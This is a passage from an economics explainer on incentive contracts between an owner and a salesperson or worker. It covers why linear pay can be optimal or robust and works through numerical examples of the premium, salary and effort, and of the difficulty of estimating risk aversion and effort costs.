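The continuous version requires that the agent can adjust his effort at every moment. Edmans and Gabaix cite a proof by Holger Mueller that linear pay is not optimal if the agent can adjust only at fixed times, however many there are. Between two such times, the total again depends on a single choice of effort plus normally distributed luck, so Mirrlees's punishments work. Martin Hellwig and Klaus Schmidt recovered linear pay with separate periods by assuming that the owner sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy output before reporting it.

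Edmans and Gabaix also derived linear pay, but without assuming exponential utility or normally distributed luck. In their model, the agent sees each period's luck before he chooses his effort for that period. With a single period, he learns ε, chooses e, and produces x = e + ε. No uncertainty remains, so whatever his attitude to risk, he maximises s(e + ε) − c(e). He chooses the effort e* that the owner wants only if the slope of s at e* + ε equals c′(e*). This must hold for every ε, so the slope is constant and pay is linear. If effort costs e²/20 and the owner wants an effort of 6, the premium is 0.6. The agent still bears risk, because he signs the contract before he learns ε.

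This argument takes the target effort as given. Finding the best target is usually the harder problem, but Edmans and Gabaix show that when the output at stake is very large relative to the agent's pay, as it may be for a chief executive, the best target for the owner is as much productive effort as possible.

### A guarantee for an owner who knows little

Holmström and Milgrom assume the owner knows everything the salesperson could do, whereas Carroll assumes she knows only some of his options and cannot assign probabilities to the others. Carroll's owner judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could leave her. In his model, both the owner and the salesperson are risk neutral, and pay can never be negative.

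Suppose she knows of one action that produces E dollars on average and costs the agent c. If she pays him a share α of output, this action gives him αE − c. Whatever he does instead must be at least as good for him. Since no action costs him less than zero, his average pay must be at least αE − c. For every dollar he receives, the owner keeps (1 − α)/α dollars, so her average profit is at least

(1 − α)/α × (αE − c) = (1 − α)(E − c/α).

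Raising α slightly lowers this guarantee by E per unit through the larger share and raises it by c/α² through the stronger incentive. The two are equal when α = √(c/E), and the guarantee is then (√E − √c)². With E = 100 and c = 25, the best share is 0.5:

| Share, α | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed average profit | 0 | 22.5 | 25 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

At a share of 0.5, the known action leaves the agent with 50 − 25 = 25. In the worst case, he also has an action that costs him nothing and produces just over 50 on average. It pays him slightly more than 25, so he prefers it, and the owner gets about 25 instead of 50.

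If she knew that his only alternative was to do nothing, she could offer a share of 0.25, which just covers his cost, and keep 75. But that share leaves him no gain from the known action, so if he has hidden options, he might prefer one that is worthless to her. A share of 0.5 leaves her with 50 instead of 75 when he has no hidden options, but guarantees her at least 25 when he does.

A bonus can leave the owner much more exposed than the half share does. Suppose the known action always produces between 60 and 140, and the owner pays 50 whenever output is at least 60. A worker who works hard gets 25 after his cost, the same as under the half share. But if he also has a free action that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing, he would choose it, and the owner would be left with about 5 on average. Under the half share, the free action would pay him only about 15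 on average, so he would ignore it.

Carroll proves that no contract of any shape guarantees more than the best linear one. A contract can be drawn as a curve of pay against output. Each action the agent might take is then a point for its average output and average pay, and all these points lie in the region enclosed by joining points on the curve with straight lines. Carroll takes the action that is worst for the owner among those the agent might accept, and draws a line that touches the edge of the region there. A contract that follows this line pays at least as much as the original at every output, so the known actions are worth at least as much to the agent. Because the line ties the owner's profit to his pay, her guarantee is at least as high as before. She can then drop any fixed payment, since it does nothing for his incentives.

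The result holds even if the owner allows for only one unknown action, but she must consider a wide range of possibilities for it, not only ones close to the actions she knows. Carroll also notes that the model does not suit cases in which the agent might steal all the output, because no contract then guarantees the owner anything.

Peter Diamond had made a related argument in 1998. As Carroll describes it, Diamond's agent chooses low or high effort and can then pick, at no extra cost, any distribution of output with the corresponding average. A linear contract is optimal because it gives him no reason to prefer one such distribution to another, although other contracts do equally well. The equal-cost assumption matters. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes let the agent choose any distribution but allow the costs to vary. Pay then depends on those costs rather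 than on how informative each result is. It rises with output if better distributions cost more, but need not be linear.

Carroll's share is below 1 for a different reason than the premium in the linear-exponential-normal model. That premium is below 1 because the agent dislikes risk, and it falls as luck becomes more variable. Carroll's agent doesn't mind risk, and the variability of luck does not appear in √(c/E). His share is below 1 because he cannot pay the owner up front, so she can't recover what she gives up by offering a larger share. If he could pay, she would rent him the business. Carroll warns against using the theorem to defend the common practice of assuming that the owner knows the agent's options and then looking for the best linear contract. In the example, that practice would give a share of 0.25, not 0.5.

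### Replies and extensions

Carroll's owner must offer a single contract, and she can do better by choosing at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, drawing the share at random gives a higher guarantee. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, then found the best way to draw it. The guarantee is the highest value of

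(αE − c)/(−ln(1 − α))

over all shares α, and the α that gives this value is the largest share the owner ever offers. With E = 100 and c = 25, the guarantee rises from 25 to about 38. The share varies between 0 and 0.62, averages about 0.36, and exceeds 0.5 about 28 percent of the time.

Randomizing the share helps because a hidden action that hurts the owner badly at one share does less damage at another. The agent sees the share before he acts, so every contract he works under is still linear. This supports Carroll's conclusion about the form of pay but not the formula for the share. The owner gains only if the agent's options are fixed before she draws the share. If the worst case could depend on the share she draws, her guarantee would go back to 25.

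Linear pay also gives the owner the best guaranteed profit when the owner knows the average result of each action but not how results vary around it. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proved this for a single measure of output, again for a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot be negative. If output lies between 0 and 200, any contract can be compared with the straight line from its pay at 0 to its pay at 200. When output is always one extreme or the other, the contract and the line pay the same, so the agent behaves the same way under both and the owner earns the same profit. The line's average pay depends only on average output, so the owner's profit from it is the same however results vary. The original contract's worst case therefore cannot be better than the line's. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extended the result to agents with several tasks.

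This protection can be expensive. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the gap between a linear contract and the optimal one can grow in proportion to the number of actions the agent can take in the worst case.

The owner may also be unsure what the agent believes about how output is produced. In *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, Rosenthal (2025) found that if both sides know how effort affects average output, the best guarantee comes from paying αx + β, or nothing when that sum is negative. Under broad conditions the contract is simply αx + β, and randomizing does not improve it.

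### When a fixed share is the wrong choice

An owner who knows what the agent can do has less reason to use linear pay. Robert Innes studied this case in 1990, with a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot be negative. Suppose effort costs the agent 25, his outside option is worth nothing, and output has three possible levels:

| | Output 0 | Output 100 | Output 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
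| Probability with low effort | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pay under the cheapest linear contract | 0 | 56 | 111 |
| Pay under a bonus for the top result only | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| Pay if he keeps everything above 80 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

All three contracts give him just enough reason to work hard. The linear one costs the owner about 56 on average and leaves her 44. She would do better to pay nothing and accept low effort, which brings in 55. The bonus for the top result costs only 31, because it pays for the result that is the strongest evidence of effort. But it gives him a reason to cheat. When output is 100, he could borrow another 100, report 200, collect 125 and repay the loan.

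Innes ruled this out by requiring that the amount the owner keeps never fall as output rises. The best contract then pays the agent nothing up to some level of output and all output above that level, as if he were repaying a loan from output. In the example, he owes 80. On average, the owner pays him 40 and keeps 60, which is more than she gets from low effort.

The loan contract works badly if the agent can gamble. Suppose he also has an action that takes no effort and produces 200 slightly more than one time in eight and otherwise nothing. Under the loan contract, he prefers this gamble to working, and the owner's average profit drops from 60 to about 10. Under the linear contract, he would still work. The owner's choice between the two contracts depends on how confident she is that he has no such gamble.

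Linear pay can also be optimal, or nearly so, for a risk-averse agent who chooses his effort only once. Azevedo and Wolff show this for logarithmic utility when pay cannot be negative. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′ equals the agent's total wealth. For the normal, Poisson, binomial and several other distributions, fe/f is linear in output, so the condition 1/u′ = λ + μ(fe/f) makes pay linear wherever it is above zero. If the first-order approach is valid, the optimal contract is either linear throughout or zero up to some level of output and linear above it.

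With exponential utility, the same condition makes pay the logarithm of a linear function of output, so pay flattens as output rises. The linear-exponential-normal model assumes exponential utility and normally distributed luck, but these alone do not make linear pay optimal. The model must also assume that the agent keeps adjusting his effort as he watches the results.

Sometimes the owner wants the agent to take risks. *Initiative* (Chade and Swinkels, 2025) studies an agent who must work hard and also choose bold projects over safe ones. Under some conditions, the best contract pays more for extreme results and less for middling ones than it would if effort were the only concern. It lowers the agent's pay less for very poor results because they may come from a bold project that failed.

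## Calculating the premium, the salary and the effort

Once the owner has settled on linear pay, she still has to choose the premium α and the salary β. The linear-exponential-normal model gives both in a few lines of algebra. In this model the salesperson chooses his effort only once, a simplification that Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 result justifies. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom consider the model best suited to piece rates, commissions and pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter.

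The model assumes the following:

- Output is x = e + ε, where luck ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- Pay is αx + β.
- Effort costs the agent ke²/2 in money, so each unit of effort costs more than the one before.
- The agent's utility is −exp(−rW), where W is his pay minus his cost of effort and r is his risk aversion.
- The principal is risk neutral.

In the example below, money is in hundreds of dollars, k = 0.01, r = 0.01, σ = 50, and the salesperson's outside option is worth 30, or 3,000 dollars a month. A risk aversion of 0.01 means he would pay about 50 dollars to avoid a coin toss in which he wins or loses 1,000 dollars.

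First-best effort is 1/k = 100. It costs the salesperson 50, which leaves a joint surplus of 50. An owner who could observe effort would pay him a flat salary of 80 and keep 20.

### What a risky income is worth

Under a linear contract, the salesperson ends up with

W = αe + β − ke²/2 + αε.

Write m for the part he can count on, αe + β − ke²/2, and z for the part that depends on luck, αε. The variance of z is v = α²σ². His average utility is then

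−exp(−rm) × E[exp(−rz)].

To find the second factor, multiply exp(−rz) by the normal density of z, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2v), and complete the square:

exp(−rz) × exp(−z²/2v) = exp(r²v/2) × exp(−(z + rv)²/2v).

The last factor is the original bell curve moved to the left by rv. Moving a curve does not change the area under it, so E[exp(−rz)] is simply exp(r²v/2). His average utility is therefore −exp(−r(m − rv/2)), the same as he would get from a certain sum of m − rv/2. This sum is his certainty equivalent:

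αe + β − ke²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

The last term is the cost of risk. (The printed version of Holmström's Nobel lecture leaves the cost of effort out of this expression, but his other presentations of the model include it.)

With exponential utility, the cost of risk does not depend on m, and if income is normally distributed, it depends only on the variance. If his income has a standard deviation of 40, the risk costs him 8. The formula also works well for ordinary ups and downs that aren't normally distributed. A coin toss that adds or subtracts 40, for example, would cost him 7.8. But the formula greatly underestimates the cost of rare disasters. If his income is 4 higher than average in 99 months out of 100 and 398 lower in the remaining month, the standard deviation is still 40, but the risk costs him almost 40.

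### How the premium determines effort

Only two terms of the certainty equivalent contain effort: αe, his share of what he produces, and ke²/2, what it costs him. One more unit of effort earns him α and costs him ke, so he works until the two are equal:

e = α/k.

In the example, effort is 100α, so every extra 0.1 of premium brings 10 more units of effort. Noise affects the agent's effort only by changing the premium the owner offers, because the agent faces the same risk however hard he works.

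The worker may also enjoy working up to a point. Suppose he would supply 20 units of effort for a flat wage and dislikes only the effort beyond that. At every premium he then supplies 20 more units than if he disliked all effort, but a higher premium raises his effort by the same amount as before, so the owner should choose the same premium. In *Lecture Slides* for a course at MIT, Holmström (2016) complains of "too many papers" that dismiss such models on the ground that they assume people dislike working.

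### The best premium

The owner keeps (1 − α)e − β on average. Adding the salesperson's certainty equivalent gives the joint surplus,

e − ke²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

The salary has dropped out, since whatever she pays he receives. She will set the salary so that he gets exactly his outside option, which leaves her with the joint surplus minus 30. She therefore wants the premium that makes the joint surplus as large as possible. With e = α/k, the joint surplus is

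α/k − α²/(2k) − rα²σ²/2,

and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

Raising the premium α increases effort at a rate of 1/k. Each extra unit of effort produces 1 and costs the salesperson α, so the gain from a higher premium is (1 − α)/k, while the cost of risk rises at a rate of rασ². At a premium of zero, the gain is positive and the extra risk costs nothing, so some premium is worthwhile. At a premium of 1, the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces, so a small cut in the premium loses almost nothing and saves on risk. The best premium therefore lies between 0 and 1.

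In the example, rkσ² = 0.25, so the premium is 1/1.25 = 0.8. At that level, a small increase in the premium raises the gain and the cost of risk at the same rate, 20 per unit of premium. The product rkσ² is the same whether money is measured in dollars or hundreds of dollars, provided r, k and σ² are all based on the same unit.

If the cost of effort is some other curve c(e), its second derivative c″ takes the place of k. But the formula only finds a local maximum, and offering no premium may be better. Suppose that the first unit of effort beyond what the salesperson does for a flat wage already costs him 0.6, with the cost of later units rising from there as before. The formula still gives a premium of 0.8, which brings 20 units of extra effort, worth 20. The effort costs him 14 and the risk costs 8, so the two of them are 2 worse off than with a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991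 paper describes this as a fixed cost of providing incentives, because a premium brings no extra effort until it is large enough to get him started, and by then it already carries a substantial risk.

### What the salary does

At a premium of 0.8, the salesperson supplies 80 units of effort, which cost him 80²/200 = 32. His pay has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the risk costs him 0.01 × 40²/2 = 8. He needs 30 + 32 + 8 = 70 on average to accept the contract. Commission brings him 0.8 × 80 = 64, so the salary is 6. In general,

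β = U − αe + ke²/2 + rα²σ²/2,

where U is his outside option in money.

| | Hidden effort | Observable effort |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 0.8 | 0 |
| Salary | 6 | 80 |
| Effort and average output | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of effort | 32 | 50 |
| Cost of risk | 8 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | 40 | 50 |
| Salesperson's certainty equivalent | 30 | 30 |
| Owner's profit | 10 | 20 |

The salary, in Holmström and Milgrom's words, "serves only to allocate" the surplus. If another employer offers the salesperson 35, the owner has to raise his salary from 6 to 11, and her profit falls from 10 to 5. If several owners compete for him until none makes a profit, his salary rises to 16 and he gets the entire surplus of 40. His premium and effort stay the same in both cases. If his outside option is worth less than 24, the salary is negative, and he pays for the right to the job.

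The salary does not affect effort, for two reasons. The salesperson receives it whatever he does, so it cannot reward extra work. And because his utility is exponential, a larger salary does not make him more willing to bear risk, so the owner has no reason to change the premium. Stole calls this independence an "artifact" of exponential utility. With logarithmic utility, for example, a larger salary would make the salesperson more willing to bear the same risk, and the owner would have to calculate the salary and the premium together.

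The contract also allows negative pay. With a salary of 6, the salesperson owes the owner money whenever output falls below −7.5, about one month in 25. An owner who cannot collect these sums would need a different contract.

### The cost of hidden effort

Hidden effort reduces the joint surplus from 50 to 40. Of the 10 lost, 8 is the cost of risk. The other 2 comes from lower effort, because the 20 missing units of effort would have produced 20 and cost the salesperson 18.

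The surplus is 80 percent of its first-best level, and the premium is 0.8. This is true in general for quadratic costs. At the best premium, effort and risk together cost

α²(1 + rkσ²)/(2k) = α/(2k),

which is half of average output. The joint surplus is the other half, α/(2k). At the first-best level, it is 1/(2k), so the ratio between them is α. Effort also falls to a fraction α of its first-best level.

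The owner's profit falls by a larger share, from 20 to 10. Stole states that profit is also α times its first-best level, but he assumes the agent's outside option is worth nothing. Here the owner must leave the salesperson 30 whether or not she can observe his effort, so a 20 percent loss of surplus halves her profit. If the salesperson's outside option were worth between 40 and 50, she would hire him only if she could observe his effort.

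### Changing risk aversion, noise and the cost of effort

The table below doubles r, σ and k one at a time.

| | Premium | Effort | First-best effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 50 |
| r = 0.02 | 0.67 | 67 | 100 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 50 |
| σ = 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50 |
| k = 0.02 | 0.67 | 33 | 50 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 25 |

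A more risk-averse salesperson must be paid more to accept the same variation in pay, so the owner makes his pay vary less and accepts lower effort. First-best effort doesn't change, because he would bear no risk if she could observe his effort.

Noisier output also lowers the premium, but the formula contains the square of σ, so doubling σ has the same effect on the premium as quadrupling risk aversion. With an outside option of 30, a surplus of 25 is too small for the owner to hire him. The model's main prediction for actual contracts is that the premium falls as noise rises.

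More noise does not always raise the cost of risk. If σ rises to 200, the premium falls to 0.2, so the salesperson's pay has a standard deviation of 40 and the risk costs 8, both as in the original example. But effort is only 20 and the surplus is 10. Lower effort now accounts for most of the lost surplus.

A higher k makes effort more costly, which lowers first-best effort from 100 to 50. It also makes the salesperson less responsive. Raising the premium by 0.1 now brings 5 more units of effort instead of 10, for the same increase in risk. Holmström explains the k in the premium formula by this second effect, because 1/k is the rate at which effort responds to the premium. Effort therefore falls for two reasons: the owner offers a smaller premium, and the salesperson does less for any given premium.

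The owner can reduce the noise by using a signal about luck, such as how far sales in the rest of the region were above or below normal. In Stole's version, if ρ is the correlation between the signal and the salesperson's luck, the premium becomes

α = 1/(1 + rkσ²(1 − ρ²)).

Suppose ρ = 0.6 and the signal also has a standard deviation of 50. The premium on his own output rises to 0.86, and the owner deducts 0.52 for each unit by which the region did better than normal, or adds 0.52 for each unit by which it did worse. Effort rises to 86 and the surplus to 43.1. The signal is therefore worth 3.1, or 310 dollars, a month to the owner.

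### How much a wrong premium costs

Substituting the numbers of the example into the joint surplus gives 100α − 62.5α², which is the same as

40 − 62.5(α − 0.8)².

The second term is the loss from choosing the wrong premium. It is small when the premium is near 0.8 because it depends on the square of the error.

| Premium | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
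| Salary needed for him to accept | 28.5 | 24 | 16.5 | 6 | −7.5 |
| Joint surplus | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Owner's profit | −12.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

A premium of 0.6 cuts effort by a quarter, from 80 to 60, but the surplus falls by only 2.5, or about 6 percent. The salesperson produces 20 less, but the cost of his effort falls by 14 and the cost of the risk he bears falls by 3.5. A premium of 1 also reduces the surplus by 2.5, although it raises effort to the first-best level. With quadratic costs, the proportional loss of surplus is always the square of the proportional error in the premium, so an error of 10 percent reduces the surplus by 1 percent and an error of 50 percent reduces it by 25 percent.

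Effort can be far from its optimal level while the parties together lose little. This matters for experiments and field studies that measure effort or output, because a shortfall of a quarter makes the loss seem much larger than it is. The loss may still matter to the owner, since she bears all of it and 2.5 is a quarter of her profit.

She would find it hard to discover the loss from her accounts. Her monthly profit has a standard deviation of 10 with a premium of 0.8 and 20 with a premium of 0.6. To be reasonably sure that the difference in averages was not luck, she would need about 320 months of each. (Output would tell her sooner that effort had changed, but not whether the change was worth its cost.)

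Small changes in the premium around its optimum have little effect on the owner's profit only if she adjusts the salary too. If she lowers the premium to 0.6 and leaves the salary at 6, the contract is worth 19.5 to the salesperson, so he takes his outside option. If she raises the premium to 1 and leaves the salary at 6, he keeps everything he produces and she loses 6 a month.

Flatness also means that a minor factor outside the model can justify a large change in the premium. Holmström applies this argument to jobs with several tasks. When the reward for one task is close to the best level for that task alone, cutting it slightly does almost no harm there. If the agent then spends more time on another task he has been neglecting, the benefit far exceeds the harm.

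Computer searches for the best contract can run into a similar difficulty. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) tested a general-purpose search program on this model, using ranges of r, k and σ over which the best premium falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The program found the correct contract from random starting points. In models with no formula for the best contract, it usually came close to the best payoffs but often settled on a different contract from the one they had found by checking a grid of possibilities. They conclude that several contracts in those models are equally good. A flat optimum would produce much the same pattern, because quite different contracts would then be nearly as good as the best.

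### Pay without a salary

A sharecropper may keep part of the harvest without receiving a wage or paying a rent. The share then both motivates him and divides the output, so the owner can no longer choose it only for its effect on the surplus.

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, worked out the best share for a landlord whose worker is risk neutral, has a quadratic cost of effort and has no outside option that she needs to match. At a share of α, he supplies α/k units of effort, as before, and she keeps

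(1 − α)α/k.

The landlord's part of the harvest is largest at α = 1/2. The cost coefficient k changes the harvest by the same proportion at every share, so a landlord who knows that costs are quadratic can choose the best share without knowing k.

With k = 0.01, a worker who receives half the output chooses an effort of 50. The landlord gets 25, and the worker gets 25 minus an effort cost of 12.5. Their joint surplus is 37.5, while the first-best surplus is 50. Hurwicz and Shapiro point out that only a worker's share of 1 is efficient, but the landlord would then receive nothing. If she could rent him the land for 37.5, he would be as well off as before, and she would have 37.5 instead of 25.

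The answer of one half depends on the shape of the cost curve. If cost rose with the cube of effort, the cost of extra effort would rise more quickly, and the landlord would do best to give the worker a one-third share.

Risk aversion does not change the landlord's calculation as long as the worker accepts the contract, because his effort is still α/k. But risk aversion makes the contract worth less to him, so he may refuse it. The salesperson in the main example values a half share with no salary at 9.4, far below his outside option of 30. To hire him without a salary, the owner has to offer a share of 0.89. He then works at level 89 and she earns 9.4, compared with 80 and 10 under the second-best contract. A better outside option would raise his share and effort further, whereas under a contract with a salary it would raise only the salary.

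The premium formula does not apply to models without a salary. In *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulate a principal who pays a risk-averse agent only a share of output. The agent's effort also reduces his satisfaction directly instead of costing him money, so neither 1/(1 + rkσ²) nor one half gives the optimal share in their model.

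## Finding the numbers the formula needs

To calculate the premium, the owner needs the salesperson's risk aversion r, the noise σ in his output and his cost of effort k. To set the salary, she also needs the value of his outside option, U. Even with the right numbers, the formula works only if she and the salesperson behave as the model assumes.

| What the model requires | How the owner could measure or test it |
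|---|---|
| She knows his risk aversion | Offer him choices between sure sums and gambles |
| She knows the noise | Look at how much his past output varied |
| She knows his cost of effort | Vary the premium and see how average output responds |
| She knows his outside option | Find out what other employers pay, or see which offers he refuses |
| He chooses exactly the effort that is best for him | Check whether his choices are consistent with one another |
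| Both hold the same correct beliefs about output | Ask both for forecasts and compare these with the results |
| She can predict how he will respond to a contract | Write down a prediction before trying the contract |

### Measuring risk aversion

The salesperson, whose r is 0.01, would pay about 50 dollars to avoid a coin toss for 1,000 dollars. If he would pay only 25 dollars, r would be 0.005, and if he would pay 100, it would be 0.02. The owner therefore has to distinguish between answers that differ by a few dozen dollars, which existing methods are not precise enough to do.

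Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, measured the risk preferences of 1,507 people with six methods. The methods gave inconsistent results on an absolute scale, the scale the premium formula needs. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They found that what people report about their own risk-taking is more stable over time than their choices in experimental tasks, and that different measures agree poorly with each other. A person who rates his willingness to take risks as 6 out of 10 may give the same answer next year, but the owner cannot use that rating in the formula because it is not on the absolute scale.

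It is hard to tell whether people's attitudes to risk really change or each method distorts them in its own way. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* points out that no experiment can test either explanation alone, because a test of one has to assume something about the other. Some people may also be confused. Goossens could reproduce the instability found among pension fund participants by assuming that some of their choices were random. Random answers can also bias the estimate. In one common task, a risk-neutral person picks the safer option in four of ten choices, while someone who answers at random picks it five times on average and so looks slightly risk-averse.

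Even a precise measure of risk aversion might not predict behaviour at work. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) describe the evidence linking risk aversion to behaviour outside the laboratory as often puzzling. They also measure other attitudes to risk, such as whether people prefer to spread independent risks. In the linear-exponential-normal model, the single parameter r determines all of these attitudes.

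VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends measuring risk attitudes with at least two procedures and a task as close as possible to the real decision. The owner could ask the salesperson how much average pay he would give up to swap a commission that varies by 4,000 dollars a month for a flat salary. If his r is 0.01, the true answer is 800 dollars. But if he knows why she is asking, he has a reason to exaggerate, because if he convinces her that r is 0.02, she will pay him about 560 dollars a month more than he needs to accept the contract.

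Holmström ran into this problem in his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He collected data from the factories for a model that would help headquarters allocate investment. The managers wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the money. He eventually advised the company to drop the project.

### Measuring noise, the cost of effort and the outside option

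Noise is the easiest of the four numbers to measure, because the owner has sales records. With 24 months of data, her estimate of σ will typically be off by about 15 percent, and her estimate of σ² by about 30 percent. The estimate also assumes he worked equally hard every month. If he was paid under a quota, he probably didn't, and some of the variation in sales came from changes in his effort.

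The cost of effort, k, is harder to find, because the owner cannot work it out from records of a single contract. Suppose the salesperson has worked for a premium of 0.5 and produced 50 on average. If he would produce nothing for a flat wage, k is 0.01. But if he would produce 20, the premium accounts for only 30 of the 50, and k is about 0.017. The owner has to change the premium to find out. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 increases average output by 20, while luck moves output by 50 in a typical month. She would need about 50 months at each premium to be reasonably sure that output had risen, and the true response could still plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice her estimate. An employer with 100 salespeople could learn as much in a month by putting half of them on each premium.

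Other employers' wages give some idea of the salesperson's outside option, but they don't show how pleasant those jobs are or whether he could get one. If he accepts a contract, that shows only that he values it at least as much as his outside option. If he refuses, he values it less, unless he is holding out for more.

### Maximising, sharing beliefs and predicting each other

Economists test whether people maximise by checking whether one fixed set of preferences could explain all their choices. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that current measures of this kind have moderate to poor reliability, so a person's score on one occasion only weakly predicts their score on the next.

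Small departures from maximising matter more to the owner than to the salesperson. If the salesperson works at level 70 instead of 80 under the best contract, he earns less commission but also saves effort, so he loses only 0.5, or 50 dollars a month, and may never notice. The owner's profit falls by 2, from 10 to 8.

Shared beliefs matter most when the agent decides whether to accept the contract. If he thinks σ is 60 when it is 50, he overestimates the cost of risk by 3.5 and refuses a contract that would have suited him. Comparing both sides' forecasts with actual sales would reveal such a disagreement, but it would not test their beliefs about effort levels he has never tried.

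DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tested how well experts can predict effort. They recruited 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each a dollar to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. The workers were divided at random among 18 treatments, seven of which differed only in how pay depended on points:

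| Pay in addition to one dollar | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| 0.1 cents per 100 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 |

208 academic experts were told the average output at piece rates of 0, 1 and 10 cents, and they forecast the remaining 15 treatments before anyone had seen those results. Their average forecasts ranked the six treatments without personal performance pay correctly. Their largest error was on the 0.1-cent piece rate. Many expected such a small payment to undermine the workers' own motivation, but it raised output by 24 percent.

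A simple model of costly effort did better on that treatment. DellaVigna and Pope assumed that workers weigh the piece rate, plus a fixed non-monetary reward for each point, against a rising cost of effort. They estimated the model's three unknowns from the same three averages the experts had seen, and it predicted output at 0.1 and 4 cents very well.

The experiment also shows that a cost function chosen for convenience can be misleading. Increasing the piece rate tenfold, from 1 cent to 10 cents, raised output by only 7 percent, whereas under the quadratic cost function in the salesperson's example, effort would have risen tenfold.

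### Which mistakes are expensive

Suppose the owner gets everything right except risk aversion, which is really 0.01:

| | She believes r = 0.005 | She believes r = 0.01 | She believes r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Surplus lost if he accepts | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Salary she offers | −4.6 | 6.0 | 18.9 |
| Salary he needs at that premium | 0.4 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| His decision | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
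| Her profit | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

If she underestimates his risk aversion by half, she sets the premium slightly too high, which would cost the two of them 0.5. But she also underestimates how much he needs to be paid to bear the risk, so the salary she offers is 4.9 too low. He turns the contract down, and they lose the whole gain of 10 from working together. If she then raises the salary to 0.4 and keeps the wrong premium, she earns 9.5.

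If she believes that r is 0.02, the wrong premium costs 1.1 and the salary is 5.6 too high. She loses the overpayment, but the two of them together do not, because he receives it. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because risk aversion affects neither his effort nor her share of output, so she earns 3.3 on average, exactly as she expected.

So the owner should worry less about the premium than about whether he will accept the whole package. An error in U, his outside option, does not affect the premium, but if she thinks U is 28 when it is 30, he refuses. An error in k can also prevent a deal. If she thinks k is 0.02, she calculates a joint surplus of 16.7, which is below his outside option, and never makes an offer.

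When she is unsure what salary he needs, she should offer a little more than her best estimate. Suppose she offers the right premium, and the salary he needs is normally distributed around her estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 3. If she offers a salary of 6, he accepts half the time and she earns 5 on average. If she offers 8.25, he accepts 77 percent of the time and she earns about 6 on average.

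If he already works for her, the problem is easier. She knows he accepts his current contract, so she can look for a new one he likes at least as much.

### What one test of two contracts reveals

In *A/B Contracts*, Georgiadis and Powell (2022) start from an existing contract and ask how much an employer can learn from an A/B test, in which she randomly assigns some workers to a second contract and compares the results.

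Their simplest case is a company that pays students a piece rate for selling knife sets. Suppose the company makes 40 dollars on each set before paying the seller 10, and each student sells 20 sets a month. Paying a dollar more per set costs about 20 dollars a month per student on existing sales, and each additional sale brings in about 30. The raise is worthwhile if each student sells at least two-thirds of a set more a month on average. The company doesn't need to know the students' cost of effort, because it can test a raise and measure their response directly.

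A test can also predict the response to a contract that nobody has tried. Suppose a salesperson makes zero, one or two sales a day, and a test contract pays him 10 dollars more per sale:

| | No sale | One sale | Two sales | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days, current contract | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Share of days, test contract | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

With the extra effort, he made two sales on some days when he would otherwise have made none. A 20 dollar bonus for making two sales in a day would reward this change as much as the higher piece rate did, so he should respond in the same way. But the bonus would cost an extra 5 dollars a day on average, compared with 10 for the higher piece rate.

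This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable to him. If he is risk-averse, the owner still needs to know how he values money so she can convert each payment into satisfaction. Georgiadis and Powell assume she knows this and prove that one test then gives her everything else she needs to find the best small change to the current contract.

An error in the owner's estimate of the salesperson's risk aversion, r, may do little harm. Suppose the premium in the main example is currently 0.6, and a test shows that output rises at a rate of 100 per unit of premium, of which the owner keeps 40. The cost of risk rises at a rate of 15 if r is 0.01 and 30 if r is 0.02, so the owner should raise the premium in either case. She would wrongly lower it only if she thought r was above about 0.027.

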